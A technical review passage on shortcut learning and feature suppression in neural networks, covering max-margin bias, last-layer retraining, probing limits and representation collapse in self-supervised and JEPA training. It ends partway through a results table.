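Real shortcuts usually have exceptions, such as the few waterbirds photographed on land in Waterbirds. A classifier that uses only the background gets these wrong, so their error term stays close to 1 and keeps pushing up the weight on the bird's shape. This should end starvation unless the classifier fits the exceptions through accidental details instead, which *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (Puli, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) shows can happen.

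In one experiment, a logistic regression model was trained on 1,000 examples with 300 entries each. The first entry, a shortcut, was +10 or −10 and agreed with the label 90% of the time. The second, the core feature, was +1 or −1 and always agreed with the label. The other 298 were random noise. In the test data, the shortcut agreed with the label only 10% of the time.

The classifier reached 100% training accuracy and a training loss of around $10^{-9}$, but its test accuracy was below 40%, worse than guessing. It was right on about 90% of new examples that fitted the shortcut and about 30% of new exceptions. It had classified the training exceptions by their noise, which didn't help with new ones.

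Puli and colleagues attribute the result to a known property of gradient descent. When a linear classifier can separate the training data perfectly, the loss approaches zero only as the weights grow toward infinity. As they grow, their direction approaches that of the max-margin classifier, which has the smallest sum of squared weights that gives every training example a margin of at least 1.

This classifier favors large features because they need smaller weights. A margin of 1 takes a weight of 1 on the core feature but only 0.1 on the shortcut, so the squared weights are 1 and 0.01. With the shortcut alone, an exception has a margin of −1 and needs 2 more. If there were only one exception, weights on its 298 noise values could supply this while adding about $4/298$, or 0.013, to the sum of squared weights. These weights would disturb the other margins slightly, and correcting for that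 would raise the sum a little, but it would still be far below the 1 that the core feature requires.

Each further exception increases the weight norm needed to fit the training set, so using noise to fit the exceptions works only if they are few compared with the number of noise entries. The paper's theorem shows that if exceptions make up less than a tenth of the training set, the inputs have enough noise entries and the shortcut is large enough, then with high probability the shortcut contributes more to the max-margin classifier's score than the core feature does. Accuracy on new exceptions is then at most 50%. The theorem also covers classifiers with fewer weights than training examples, so having too many weights is not the whole cause.

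The noise matters to the argument because, as Puli and colleagues point out, an earlier analysis that left it out concluded that training learns only the core feature.

Their remedy is to make the margins equal. A classifier that uses the shortcut gives larger margins to the examples that fit it than to the exceptions. In the linear task, with fewer entries than examples, the only classifier that gives every example the same positive margin uses the core feature alone. The team therefore tested several losses, including spectral decoupling, that penalise margins that grow too large. The table gives worst-group test accuracy, averaged over two runs. In CivilComments, the task is to spot toxic online comments, and mentions of certain groups of people are a shortcut.

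| Training | Group labels used to choose settings | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Yes | 70.8% | 72.8% | 60.1% |
| Spectral decoupling | Yes | 80.5% | 81.4% | 69.9% |
| Ordinary | No | 69.1% | 57.5% | 60.7% |
| Spectral decoupling | No | 78.7% | 70.3% | 67.8% |

Ordinary training scored far higher on CelebA here than the 40.4% in Pezeshki and colleagues' comparison. Changing only the learning rate and the penalty on large weights moved its worst-group accuracy by more than 20 points. So much of the reported gain from spectral decoupling on CelebA probably came from comparing it with a poorly tuned baseline, though a gain of about nine points remains. Puli and colleagues suggest that high values of these two settings work because they also keep margins from growing.

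### Where the explanations disagree

The three explanations predict similar failures but give different causes. Puli and colleagues argue that simplicity bias cannot explain the failure on their linear task, because the shortcut and the core feature are equally simple. They add that simplicity bias describes only the start of training and does not explain why the network fails to learn the better feature later. This is a fair criticism of Shah and colleagues' theorem, which covers a few training steps. But in Shah and colleagues' experiments, the networks trained until they fitted the data and still did not use the complex features.

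Puli and colleagues disagree with the gradient starvation account about why its remedy, spectral decoupling, works. The starvation theorem cannot explain the remedy's success in the linear task, because the task violates one of the theorem's assumptions. They attribute the benefit to more equal margins. Neither explanation leads to a remedy for the two-entry example, where every training example already has the same margin and any loss that depends only on the margin produces updates in the ratio 3 to 1. Changing the ratio would require training examples on which the two entries disagree.

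Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, object that strength, as used in gradient starvation, mixes two properties. Predictivity is how reliably a feature indicates the label, and availability is how easily a model can extract it from the input. They generated data in which they could vary the two separately, changing availability mostly by making one feature larger. They then compared each trained model with the statistically best classifier, because some reliance on a shortcut can be optimal on the training distribution.

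Nonlinear networks relied too heavily on the more available feature. They did so when that feature was 64 times as large as the core feature, even though it predicted only 85% of labels and the core feature predicted 90%. The bias grew with the number of layers. Linear models had little bias, and the accompanying theory predicts none.

Whether a linear model favors a shortcut depends on the data, which is why this result differs from the linear examples above. In Hermann and colleagues' data, the classes overlap, so no linear classifier can get every example right. The loss therefore has a minimum at finite weights, and rescaling a feature changes its weight there but not the predictions. Their data also contain no separate noise that the model could use to fit exceptions. In the two-entry example and in Puli and colleagues' task, a perfect linear classifier exists, so the weights grow without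 limit and the size of a feature continues to matter.

According to the theory, a network built from ReLU units, which pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero, is more sensitive to the feature with the larger $a_i \mu_i$. Here $a_i$ is the feature's size and $\mu_i$ increases with its predictivity. The network can therefore be more sensitive to the less predictive feature if that feature is large enough. The proof relies on several approximations, and the two sensitivities differ only from the ninth derivative onwards, so the result gives the direction of the bias but little information about its size.

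Experiments with images supported the idea that size matters. The team drew a circle and a square, and the colour of each indicated the label. ResNet-18, a small image network, relied more on the larger shape's colour, even when that colour was less reliable. On Waterbirds, shrinking the background or removing its colour improved accuracy on birds in the "wrong" setting. This fits the idea that backgrounds are common shortcuts partly because they fill much of the picture.

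### When more data removes a shortcut or adds one

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, use a different idea of simplicity to predict how the preference depends on the amount of training data. They treat a trained network as a way to compress the labels of $N$ examples. The total length of the description, in bits, is

$$L(p) + N \cdot D(p)$$

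Here $L(p)$ is the cost of describing a rule $p$, and $D(p)$ is the average cost of correcting the rule's predictions on one example. A complex rule costs more to describe but may need fewer corrections. It becomes the shorter choice when

$$N > \frac{L_{\text{complex}} - L_{\text{simple}}}{D_{\text{simple}} - D_{\text{complex}}}$$

For example, if the complex rule takes 1,000 more bits to describe and saves 0.1 bit per example, the switch comes at 10,000 examples.

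More data can help or harm, depending on which rule is more complex. Experiments on coloured digits tested both cases. In the first, colour was the simpler but less reliable feature. Networks used it when data were scarce and switched to the digit's shape when they had more. In the second, each image also carried a small watermark that predicted the label very well within the training environments, but using it required memorising many arbitrary patterns. Networks first relied on the digit, then switched to the watermarks as the training set grew. This switch would improve predictions on data from the training source, so ordinary validation would favour it.

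The team varied how reliable the features were and how many watermark patterns there were, and found a correlation of 0.976 between the predicted switch points and those of real networks. They estimated a rule's description length from how much data a network needed to learn its feature alone, so "simple" here means "quick to learn". The theory predicts what happens when two features compete, but it therefore doesn't explain why a feature is quick to learn. It also assumes that each rule uses a separate feature and that the switch is sudden, whereas the networks shifted gradually and sometimes used both features.

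The formula suggests an explanation for Shah and colleagues' 95% result. A perfect slab feature saves a full bit per example compared with guessing when it is the only feature, but just 0.1 bit when there is also a linear feature that is uninformative in only 10% of cases. Learning the slab should then take up to ten times as much data, so a training set that was large enough without the linear feature could have been too small with it. Training the same networks on a much larger set would test this. If a shortcut has no exceptions at all, as in the two-entry example, the core feature saves nothing, and no amount of similar data would make the network switch to it.

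### Changing which feature the network prefers

Simplicity bias also appears to reduce ordinary accuracy on some real images. In *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning*, Şirin, Hou and colleagues (2026) studied tasks that depend on fine texture, such as classifying tissue samples, fabrics and types of ground. They split each image into components ranging from low frequencies (such as gradual changes in shading) to high frequencies (such as the weave of a cloth). Networks trained on the full images relied mostly on a few of the lowest frequencies.

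The team then removed those frequencies from the training and test images and retrained the networks. Accuracy on data from the same source rose by up to 10%. For a ResNet-50 on tissue images, it rose from 84% to 88%. On CIFAR-10, where the shapes of objects matter more, it rose by only 0.6%.

The original networks had access to the information in the higher frequencies but did not make full use of it. The gain shows that, on real data as well as artificial data, a network can reach a reasonable validation accuracy without fully using a better feature. Suppression may not have been the only cause, because removing the low frequencies also removes irrelevant variation in lighting from the test images.

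The shortcut had a greater effect when the images were altered. Artificial fog, which mainly changes low frequencies, lowered the accuracy of the original networks by as much as 70%. Removing the low frequencies improved accuracy on foggy images by up to 40%. Blurring did little harm to the original networks but more to some of the retrained ones, which now depended on fine detail.

Removing low frequencies affected large pretrained models differently. DINOv2, which learned from images alone, gained up to 1.5% in accuracy on ground types, while CLIP, which learned from images with captions, lost accuracy sharply.

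Changing the network's design can change the preference even when the images stay the same. In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) replaced the ReLU activation function, which each hidden unit applies to its input, with functions learned for each task. An inner loop trained a network with a fixed function, and an outer loop adjusted the function to improve validation accuracy. They started each round with new random weights so that the resulting function would also work in later training runs.

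One experiment used ten classes of images that combined a handwritten digit with a photograph, both of which predicted the label. Networks with ReLU used the digit, and their accuracy was at chance when only the photograph was informative. Replacing ReLU with one learned activation function made the networks rely more on the photograph, while another made them rely even more on the digit, although the training data was the same. How hard a feature is to learn therefore depends partly on the network.

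This is not yet a practical remedy for an unknown shortcut, because the team had to know which feature they wanted. To learn the function that favored photographs, they needed validation images in which only the photograph predicted the label. Accuracy on the photographs also stayed below that of a network trained on photographs alone. The change was partly temporary, since the networks went back to relying mainly on the digits when training continued for long enough.

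## Whether a suppressed feature is missing or only unused

A network can fail on the core feature because its representation doesn't encode the feature, or because the readout gives the feature too little weight. If the readout is at fault, training a new one on a few hundred examples may be enough. If the representation lacks the feature, the rest of the network needs more training too, probably on different data. Accuracy alone can't distinguish the two cases, and neither can Shah and colleagues' randomisation test, which measures only outputs.

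### Birds without backgrounds

The Waterbirds training set has 3,498 landbirds on land, 184 landbirds on water, 1,057 waterbirds on water and 56 waterbirds on land, so the background matches the bird in 95% of the images. In the validation and test sets, each type of bird appears equally often on land and on water.

The birds and backgrounds come from separate photographs, so researchers can remove one and keep the other. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) took ResNet-50 networks pretrained on ImageNet and trained them on several versions of the dataset. They tested each network on the usual images and on the same birds against a plain grey background.

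| Training images | Worst-group accuracy, usual backgrounds | Worst-group accuracy, grey background |
|---|---|---|
| Background matches bird in 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| Background matches bird in 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| Background matches bird in 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |
| Grey backgrounds only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

The network in the third row was trained without any birds on the "wrong" background. It misclassified most of the worst group, but when the backgrounds were removed, it did almost as well as a network trained only on grey backgrounds. Its readout had not changed, so it must already have been using the bird's appearance, which the background had outweighed. The raw scores fit this explanation, since the score for a full image was close to the sum of the scores for the bird alone and the background alone. For example, if a waterbird adds 2 to the "waterbird" score and a land background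 subtracts 3, the answer is wrong even though the network has recognised the bird.

The same pattern appeared when the team reversed the task, so that the network had to identify the background and the bird was the shortcut. Worst-group accuracy was 36.1% after training on perfectly matched images, but 92.7% when the birds were removed.

### Retraining the readout

If the representation encodes the bird, a better-weighted readout should repair the classifier. Kirichenko and colleagues call their method deep feature reweighting. It has five steps:

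1. Train the network on the full training set in the ordinary way. Then freeze it and discard its readout.
2. Take held-out examples with known groups. Keep every example from the smallest group and an equal number, drawn at random, from each of the others. The shortcut no longer predicts the label in this balanced set.
3. Run the balanced set through the frozen network and rescale each entry of the representation to have mean zero and standard deviation one.
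4. Fit a new linear readout to these vectors.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 ten times with different random subsets, and average the weights.

With two labels, written $y_i = \pm 1$, and representations $h_i$, step 4 minimises

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log\left(1 + e^{-y_i (w \cdot h_i + b)}\right) + \lambda \sum_j |w_j|$$

The first term is cross-entropy. The second penalises large weights and sets many of them to exactly zero. The penalty matters because the balanced set for Waterbirds has only about 500 images, while each vector has 2,048 entries, so a readout could easily fit the labels by chance. Without the penalty, worst-group accuracy after retraining was 87.7% instead of 92.9%.

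| Dataset | Worst group, original readout | Worst group, new readout | Average, original readout | Average, new readout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% | 98.1% | 94.2% |
| CelebA | 46.9% | 88.3% | 95.3% | 91.3% |
| MultiNLI | 65.9% | 74.7% | 82.8% | 82.1% |
| CivilComments | 55.6% | 70.1% | 92.1% | 87.2% |

The averages weight each group by its share of the training data. The shortcut helps on that data, so a readout that relies on it less scores lower. Someone choosing between the two readouts by validation accuracy on data like the training set would keep the original.

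The balanced examples should be new to the network. When Kirichenko and colleagues fitted the new readout to balanced CelebA images that the network had already trained on, worst-group accuracy reached only 80.7%. The network had probably fitted the exceptions among those images through accidental details, as in Puli and colleagues' experiment, so the new readout could rely on those details too. In another run, the team trained the network without the exceptions and used them only to fit the readout. Worst-group accuracy then rose from 21.7% to 89.0%.

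Retraining the readout also helps explain why other remedies work. Group DRO, introduced by Sagawa and colleagues, trains the whole network to reduce the loss of whichever group is doing worst, and it needs a group label for every training example. Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues compared it with ordinary training on Waterbirds in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2022). Worst-group accuracy was 90.6% with group DRO and 68.8% with ordinary training. After they retrained both readouts, it was 90% with group DRO and 91.1% with ordinary training. Across six datasets, including satellite images and chest X-rays, no robust training method they tried beat ordinary training by more than one or two points once the readouts were retrained. So group DRO's advantage came mostly from a better readout, and it did little to improve the representation.

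Izmailov and colleagues also found that average accuracy was a useful guide to the quality of the representation. They trained 78 networks on each of Waterbirds and CelebA, and 40 on each of two other image datasets, using many architectures and kinds of pretraining. On three of the four datasets, networks with higher average accuracy also had higher worst-group accuracy after retraining, and the relationship was nearly linear. On Waterbirds and CelebA, worst-group accuracy before retraining followed average accuracy less closely. Because the networks differed greatly in design, the result may not help in choosing between two runs of the same training procedure.

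### Dominoes

Results on Waterbirds are weak evidence that training on a shortcut still teaches the core feature, because the networks had already been trained on ImageNet. Izmailov and colleagues took a ResNet-50 that had never trained on Waterbirds, fitted only a new readout, and reached a worst-group accuracy of 88.2%. They advise against using Waterbirds as a main measure of how well a method learns features.

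Kirichenko and colleagues also tested networks that started from random weights, using images called Dominoes. The top half of each image is a handwritten 0 or 1, which is the shortcut. The bottom half is the core feature, which comes in three versions: a handwritten 7 or 9, a coat or a dress, and a car or a truck. The last version uses the same kind of image as Shah and colleagues' experiment with digits and photographs.

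When the top half matched the label in every training image, the networks had a worst-group accuracy of 0%. But a new readout fitted to balanced data told 7s from 9s with about 99% worst-group accuracy. A representation can therefore be enough to classify images almost perfectly even when the network always gets them wrong.

Accurate decoding doesn't prove that a network learned the core feature from the labels. A network that learns to recognise 0s and 1s presumably learns about edges and strokes, which could help with other pictures too. To check, the team trained networks on the top halves alone and then fitted a readout for the bottom halves. Its accuracy was 92.5% for the 7s and 9s, 92.1% for the clothes and 61.4% for the vehicles. With a perfect shortcut, decoding from networks trained on whole images was clearly better than this baseline only for the 7s and 9s. It was about the same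 for the clothes and vehicles, so there is no sign that those networks learned the core feature from the labels. For vehicles, the new readout was also not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

When the top half matched the label in 99% of training images instead of all of them, decoding beat the baseline in all three versions and came close to the accuracy of networks trained on the bottom halves alone.

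### When a decoder finds little

Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, found that a network could largely fail to represent the feature that better predicted the label. Their inputs were lists of 32 zeros and ones. Half of each list contained an easy feature, which a linear layer could extract. The other half contained a hard feature based on exclusive-or, which for two inputs is true when exactly one of them is 1. The hard feature agreed with the label in 90% of examples, and they varied how often the easy one did.

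The five-layer networks preferred the easy feature even when it agreed with the label only 80% of the time. Linear probes on the last hidden layer could read the hard feature reliably only in networks whose outputs depended on it. Nonlinear decoders did little better, so nonlinear encoding does not explain why the linear probes failed in the other networks.

The layer still carried information about the individual inputs. A probe could recover a single one with about 80% accuracy even when the feature it belonged to did not predict the label. But exclusive-or needs more than one input. If two inputs are each recovered correctly 80% of the time and the errors are independent, their exclusive-or is correct when both are right or both are wrong:

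$$0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.68$$

A feature can therefore become hard to recover even though the information needed to compute it remains. The networks trained on only 256 examples, and the team used 512 for decoding and evaluation, so a decoder with more data might have recovered more.

Hermann and Lampinen also trained image networks on pictures that each showed one shape with one colour and one texture. When colour and shape both predicted the label perfectly, probes read colour almost perfectly and shape much less accurately. In some layers of AlexNet, an older image classifier, shape was harder to read than in a network with random, untrained weights, so training had partly removed a feature that predicted every label. Suppression was usually incomplete, though, and probes often read even irrelevant features better than chance. The networks favoured colour over shape and shape over texture,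 and before training, probes also read colour best and texture worst.

### Weakly encoded but still used

A feature can occupy little of the representation and still determine an output. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, removed the competition between features by giving each its own output. A small network had to output the value of one input, which was easy, and whether the sum of four others was odd, which was hard. It computed both perfectly on test data.

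The team then measured how much of the variation in the representations each feature accounted for. They predicted every representation $h_i$ from the feature's value alone, and compared the errors with the total variation around the mean $\bar{h}$:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i \|h_i - \hat{h}_i\|^2}{\sum_i \|h_i - \bar{h}\|^2}$$

where $\hat{h}_i$ is the predicted representation. The easy feature accounted for far more of the variation. The two directions with the greatest variance separated the inputs by the easy feature alone. When the team kept only those two directions, the network still reported the easy feature perfectly, but its accuracy on the hard one was at chance until they kept at least four. A researcher who plotted the two main directions could easily conclude that the network had never learned the hard feature.

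Part of the imbalance comes from the order of learning, since teaching the network the hard feature first reduced it but did not eliminate it. The direction of the bias depends on the architecture and the task. On images of single objects, ResNets' representations varied more with shape than with colour, although the networks learned colour first.

The imbalance can create a new shortcut when someone reuses the representation. Lampinen and colleagues trained new classifiers on the frozen vectors, using labels that both features predicted equally well. When both were highly predictive, the classifiers relied mainly on the easy feature. A new classifier therefore reliably fixes the problem only if its training data separate the core feature from the shortcut, as a balanced set does.

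### When core features and shortcuts are mixed

Even with balanced data, a new readout may not remove the shortcut's influence. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, applied the method to photographs of skin lesions. Nearly half of the benign lesions in the training data, but none of the malignant ones, had a coloured patch on the skin nearby. To complete the balanced sets, the team pasted patches onto some malignant images.

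| Group | Original readout | New readout |
|---|---|---|
| Benign, no patch | 94.3% | 77.7% |
| Benign, patch | 100% | 95.8% |
| Malignant, no patch | 64.4% | 85.8% |
| Malignant, patch | 65.0% | 98.6% |

Le and colleagues report that retraining raised accuracy on malignant lesions without a patch from 64.4% to 85.8%. But the worst-group gain is smaller, because the lowest accuracy after retraining was 77.7%, on benign lesions without a patch. The patch may not have caused the low accuracy on malignant lesions before retraining, since that accuracy was about the same with and without one. The training set had more than seven benign images for every malignant one, and correcting that imbalance could explain much of the change.

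After retraining, accuracy in both classes was 13 to 18 points higher when a patch was present, so the patch still affected the answers. This is possibly because the pasted patches looked different from the real ones, and a readout could use that difference to tell malignant from benign. Le and colleagues examined maps of where individual units responded and found that some units that kept a large weight responded to the lesion when it was alone but switched to the patch when there was one. A linear readout can subtract the patch's effect if another unit isolates it, but it can't easily undo this switch. The team cautions that such maps may be inaccurate.

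Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Feature Contamination*, describe a kind of mixing that needs no shortcut. They took large pretrained networks such as CLIP, whose accuracy holds up unusually well under distribution shift, and for each one trained a randomly initialized student with the same architecture to reproduce its representations. They then fitted linear probes to each pretrained network and its student on the same training data, and tested the probes before and after a shift.

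The students nearly matched their teachers on in-distribution data but did much worse after the shift. The team measured a network's robustness as its accuracy on shifted data minus that of standard networks with the same in-distribution accuracy. The students closed only about half the gap between standard networks and the teachers on datasets based on ImageNet, and even less on wildlife photographs and on a collection of drawings, paintings and photographs.

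The proposed cause is that networks learn background features even when these have no correlation with the label. Suppose an input is $x = y c\,u + b\,v$, where $u$ is the core direction, $v$ is the background direction, and $c$ and $b$ are positive amounts independent of the label $y = \pm 1$. Early in training, when a hidden unit that supports the label $+1$ is active, its update is roughly proportional to $yx$, whose background part is $yb$. For a linear unit, which is always active, this part averages to zero because both labels are equally common. A ReLU unit that has begun to detect the core feature is active mostly when $y = +1$, so it receives few of the cancelling updates from the other class, and its weight on the background grows.

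This does no harm while $b$ stays positive. If a shift makes $b$ negative, the background lowers the unit's input and can keep the unit from activating even though the core feature is present. Zhang and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, a network with one hidden layer can fail in this way and linear networks do not. In such a case the network has learned the core feature and uses it, but the feature shares its units with the background.

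The student experiment alone does not establish that mechanism. The students had to match their teachers only on the training images, and D'Amour and colleagues had shown that networks with nearly the same in-distribution score can behave differently when the data distribution shifts. Contamination is one explanation for why training would produce a student that depends on the background.

### Why the results differ

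Most of these findings are compatible because they come from different conditions. Pretraining made the largest difference on Waterbirds. When Kirichenko and colleagues started from random weights, a new readout raised worst-group accuracy from 6.9% to only 53.9%, which is close to chance. With 4,795 training images, the network had not learned a usable representation of the birds. On CelebA, which has about 34 times as many training images, a new readout raised worst-group accuracy from 39.8% to 85.0% without pretraining.

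The strength of the correlation also matters. The same team trained small networks, again from random weights, on digits in five classes, each usually shown in its own colour. The table gives worst-group accuracy. Networks trained with no correlation between colour and class scored 94.5%.

| Colour matches class in training | Original readout | New readout |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 85.1% | 93.8% |
| 90% | 66.0% | 92.6% |
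| 95% | 40.8% | 91.6% |
| 99.5% | 0% | 80.4% |
| 100% | 0% | 77.3% |

Between 80% and 95%, the original network's accuracy fell by 44 points, while the accuracy a new readout could reach fell by only about two. The drop in this range is therefore almost entirely due to the readout. Nearer to 100%, the representation also gets worse, which fits the account of suppression in which the network learns the core feature from its errors on the exceptions. The 77.3% may overstate what the network learned about digits from the labels, since a readout can also find useful features in an untrained network.

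The difficulty of the core feature explains much of what remains. Under strong competition, exclusive-or and the difference between cars and trucks were hard to decode, but the difference between 7 and 9 was not. In large classifiers, a suppressed feature can be partly missing and partly unused. A standard ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet classified 21.4% of images with conflicting shape and texture by their shape. Retraining only its readout on images with altered textures raised this to 34.0%, and training the whole network on those images raised it to 81.4%. The original network therefore held some shape information that its readout underweighted, but retraining the readout produced only part of the increase that training the whole network did.

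When the representation lacks the feature, a small balanced set may not be enough to teach it. Kirichenko and colleagues trained all the layers of a network from scratch on the balanced Waterbirds images, and worst-group accuracy was 35.6%.

### What a probe can prove

A new readout fitted to balanced data is a linear probe for the label, so these experiments have the same limits as other probing studies. A successful probe shows that a linear map can recover the feature from the representation, but not that the original network used the feature. On Dominoes, the probe distinguished 7s from 9s almost perfectly in a network whose own predictions followed the digit above them.

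A successful probe also doesn't show that training created the feature. Hermann and Lampinen could decode colour perfectly from the final convolutional layer of an untrained AlexNet. A fair test therefore needs a baseline, such as the same architecture with random weights or a network trained only on the shortcut.

The data used to fit the probe also matter. A probe for bird type fitted to the original Waterbirds training images could reach 95% accuracy on them using only the background, so that accuracy would not show whether the representation encodes the bird.

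To find out whether a network uses a feature, researchers have to change the feature and see how the output responds. In their small network, Lampinen and colleagues estimated the average difference between representations with and without each feature, then added or subtracted multiples of that difference. Changing the hard feature this way flipped the network's answer about it on every test input, and didn't affect the answers about the easy feature unless the change was extremely large. The two values of the hard feature lay closer together than those of the easy one, so the hard feature was harder to see in the representation, but a smaller change was enough to flip the answers about it.

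## Self-supervised training that a collapsed representation can satisfy

Most of the networks described so far learned from labels that people supplied. Self-supervised training instead creates a task from unlabelled data. Researchers then usually freeze the network and fit a readout for whatever they want to classify. In many of these methods, the network produces both the prediction and the target, so it can lower its loss by making all the targets alike.

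### A constant vector with zero loss

A common task starts from two random views of each photograph, such as two crops with different colours. The encoder, the network $f$ that turns an input into its representation, should give both views the same vector. The loss is the average squared distance between them:

$$L = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \left\| f(x_i^{(1)}) - f(x_i^{(2)}) \right\|^2$$

In complete collapse, the encoder ignores its input and always returns the same vector $c$. The two views of every photograph then match, so the loss is zero, its lowest possible value. No readout could distinguish a bird from a car using $c$, but the loss on held-out photographs is also zero, so a validation set doesn't reveal the failure.

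In dimensional collapse, the vectors still vary, but only along a few directions of activation space. For example, an encoder might place every photograph at one of two points on a line, depending on whether the scene is indoors or outdoors. It would usually place two views of the same photograph at the same point, so the loss would still be close to zero.

Adding a second task doesn't necessarily prevent collapse. In *Three Necessary Principles for Self-Supervised Visual Representation Learning*, Giakoumoglou, Giakoumoglou and Stathaki (2026) study encoders that must also predict the representations of hidden parts of an image from the visible parts. They prove that a constant encoder still reaches zero loss, because a constant vector is trivial to predict.

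### What the usual safeguards prevent

A contrastive loss also pushes different photographs apart. Given one view, the network has to pick out the other view of the same photograph from $K$ candidates:

$$\ell = -\log \frac{e^{s_{+}/\tau}}{\sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{s_k/\tau}}$$

Here $s_k$ is the similarity between the view and candidate $k$, $s_+$ is the similarity to the correct candidate, and $\tau$ is a constant. If all vectors are the same, all similarities are equal and the loss is $\log K$, or 6.2 with $K = 512$ candidates. Complete collapse therefore no longer minimises the loss. Dimensional collapse remains possible, because telling 512 photographs apart can require far fewer directions than the representation has. Giakoumoglou and colleagues also argue that the push between photographs doesn't get stronger as their vectors become more alike, so it may be too weak to stop a gradual loss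 of directions.

A stop-gradient treats one of the two vectors as a fixed target when computing the update. This changes the path training takes, but a constant encoder still has zero loss. Many methods also compute the target with a momentum encoder, a second copy of the network whose weights are a running average of the first copy's. If the first copy settles at a collapsed solution, the average settles there too. Both techniques often prevent collapse in practice, but neither is guaranteed to.

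A variance term penalises any entry of the vector that varies too little across a batch of inputs. It rules out a constant vector, but it allows an encoder to compute one varying number $a$ and return $(a, a, a, a)$. Every entry then varies enough, but all the vectors lie on one line. A covariance term rules this out by penalising correlations between entries. Together the two terms spread the vectors over many directions, but they do not determine whether those directions separate birds from cars.

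### Effective rank

Effective rank measures how many directions the representations use. To compute it, a researcher collects the vectors for many inputs, subtracts their mean, and finds the variance $\lambda_i$ along each principal direction. Each direction's share of the total variance is $p_i = \lambda_i / \sum_j \lambda_j$. The effective rank is the exponential of the entropy of these shares:

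$$\text{effective rank} = \exp\left(-\sum_i p_i \log p_i\right)$$

Four equal shares give an effective rank of 4. Shares of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 give about 1.18, although the vectors still vary in four directions.

Effective rank can be low even when no information is missing. Two directions with equal variance have an effective rank of 2. Stretching one of them tenfold multiplies its variance by a hundred, so their shares of the total variance become about 0.99 and 0.01, and the effective rank falls to about 1.06. But a readout can undo the stretching by dividing its weight on that direction by ten.

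Published figures are often not comparable, because some papers compute the shares from singular values instead of variances. Singular values are proportional to the square roots of the variances, so using them makes the shares more even. This raises the result from 1.06 to 1.36 in the stretching example, and from 1.18 to 2.23 in the example with four unequal shares. Papers also differ in which layer they measure and whether they subtract the mean.

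*RankMe* (Garrido, Balestriero and colleagues, 2023) proposes using effective rank to choose between self-supervised models. The user runs the same unlabelled images through each model, computes the effective rank of its vectors, and prefers the model with the highest. The method needs no labels and no trained readout, which makes it attractive when the training loss is a poor guide to how useful a model will be.

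But the model with the highest effective rank isn't always the best. Giakoumoglou and colleagues trained small image encoders on STL-10, a ten-class dataset, and then fitted linear probes. All the encoders in the table also learned to predict hidden parts of the image. SIGReg and RDMReg are regularisers, penalties that push the vectors towards a chosen spread-out distribution.

| Loss for matching views | Regulariser | Effective rank | Probe accuracy |
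|---|---|---|---|
| Squared distance | None | 164.5 | 38.7% |
| Squared distance | SIGReg | 9.4 | 49.2% |
| Contrastive | None | 167.7 | 51.6% |
| Contrastive | SIGReg | 87.5 | 55.0% |
| Contrastive | RDMReg | 109.8 | 55.1% |
| Contrastive | Variance and covariance terms | 248.4 | 51.1% |

Choosing the highest effective rank would have lowered accuracy by four percentage points. The second encoder did much better than the first, even though its effective rank was far lower. One reason may be that the ranks were measured on the output of a projector (a few extra layers between the encoder and the loss), and the encoder itself may have kept more directions.

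The effective rank of 164.5 in the first row is also suspect, because Giakoumoglou and colleagues describe that encoder as collapsed and their plot of its variances shows a few dominant directions. The contrastive encoders are better evidence, and among them effective rank and accuracy did not rise together.

The same experiments tested what the stop-gradient and the momentum encoder add once a regulariser is present. Accuracy was 55.0% with a stop-gradient, 57.5% with a momentum encoder and 55.9% with neither. With neither, the network began to collapse early in training but recovered, so the regulariser was enough to prevent lasting collapse here.

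### Joint-embedding predictive training

A joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) learns by predicting representations. A context encoder processes an input with parts hidden, a target encoder processes the whole input, and a predictor estimates the target encoder's output from the context encoder's output. The target encoder is usually a momentum encoder behind a stop-gradient. Because the targets are representations, the encoder can leave out unpredictable detail, such as the exact position of every leaf, but it can also leave out all information about the input.

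De Melo Costa, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Drive vs. Decay*, worked out when a linear version of this system escapes from collapse. One direction is enough to see the idea. Let $x$ be the input and $x_1$ the same input after masking, which sometimes sets it to zero. The encoder multiplies its input by $w$, and the predictor multiplies the result by $p$. If the target encoder closely follows the context encoder, gradient descent changes $w$ at the rate

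$$\frac{dw}{dt} = \underbrace{p\,\mathbb{E}[x x_1]}_{\gamma}\, w \;-\; \underbrace{p^2\,\mathbb{E}[x_1^2]}_{\sigma}\, w$$

The driving term $\gamma$ makes the representation grow, and the decay term $\sigma$ shrinks it. At $w = 0$ the representation is collapsed and stays that way. A small $w$ grows if the ratio $\mu = \gamma/\sigma$ is above 1 and shrinks to zero if it is below 1. With this kind of masking the two averages are equal, so $\mu = 1/p$, where $p$ is the predictor's value. A small $w$ therefore grows if $p$ starts at 0.5 and collapses if $p$ starts at 2.

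In the full linear theory, each direction has its own ratio, and the number of directions with a ratio above 1 limits how many directions the representation can use. A smaller initial predictor or more similar views can raise the ratio. The speed of the momentum encoder affects how fast a direction grows or shrinks, but in this theory it does not determine which happens.

De Melo Costa and colleagues tested this on three tabular datasets, which consist of rows of numbers and categories. The number of directions the theory allowed correlated with the measured effective rank at 0.91 on two datasets and 0.62 on the third. The next table gives averages over all three datasets for models with linear encoders. Accuracy is on a relative scale within each dataset, and effective rank is calculated from singular values.

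| Initial predictor size | Share of input visible | Final training loss | Final effective rank | Relative test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Low | 0.0180 | 4.56 | 0.509 |
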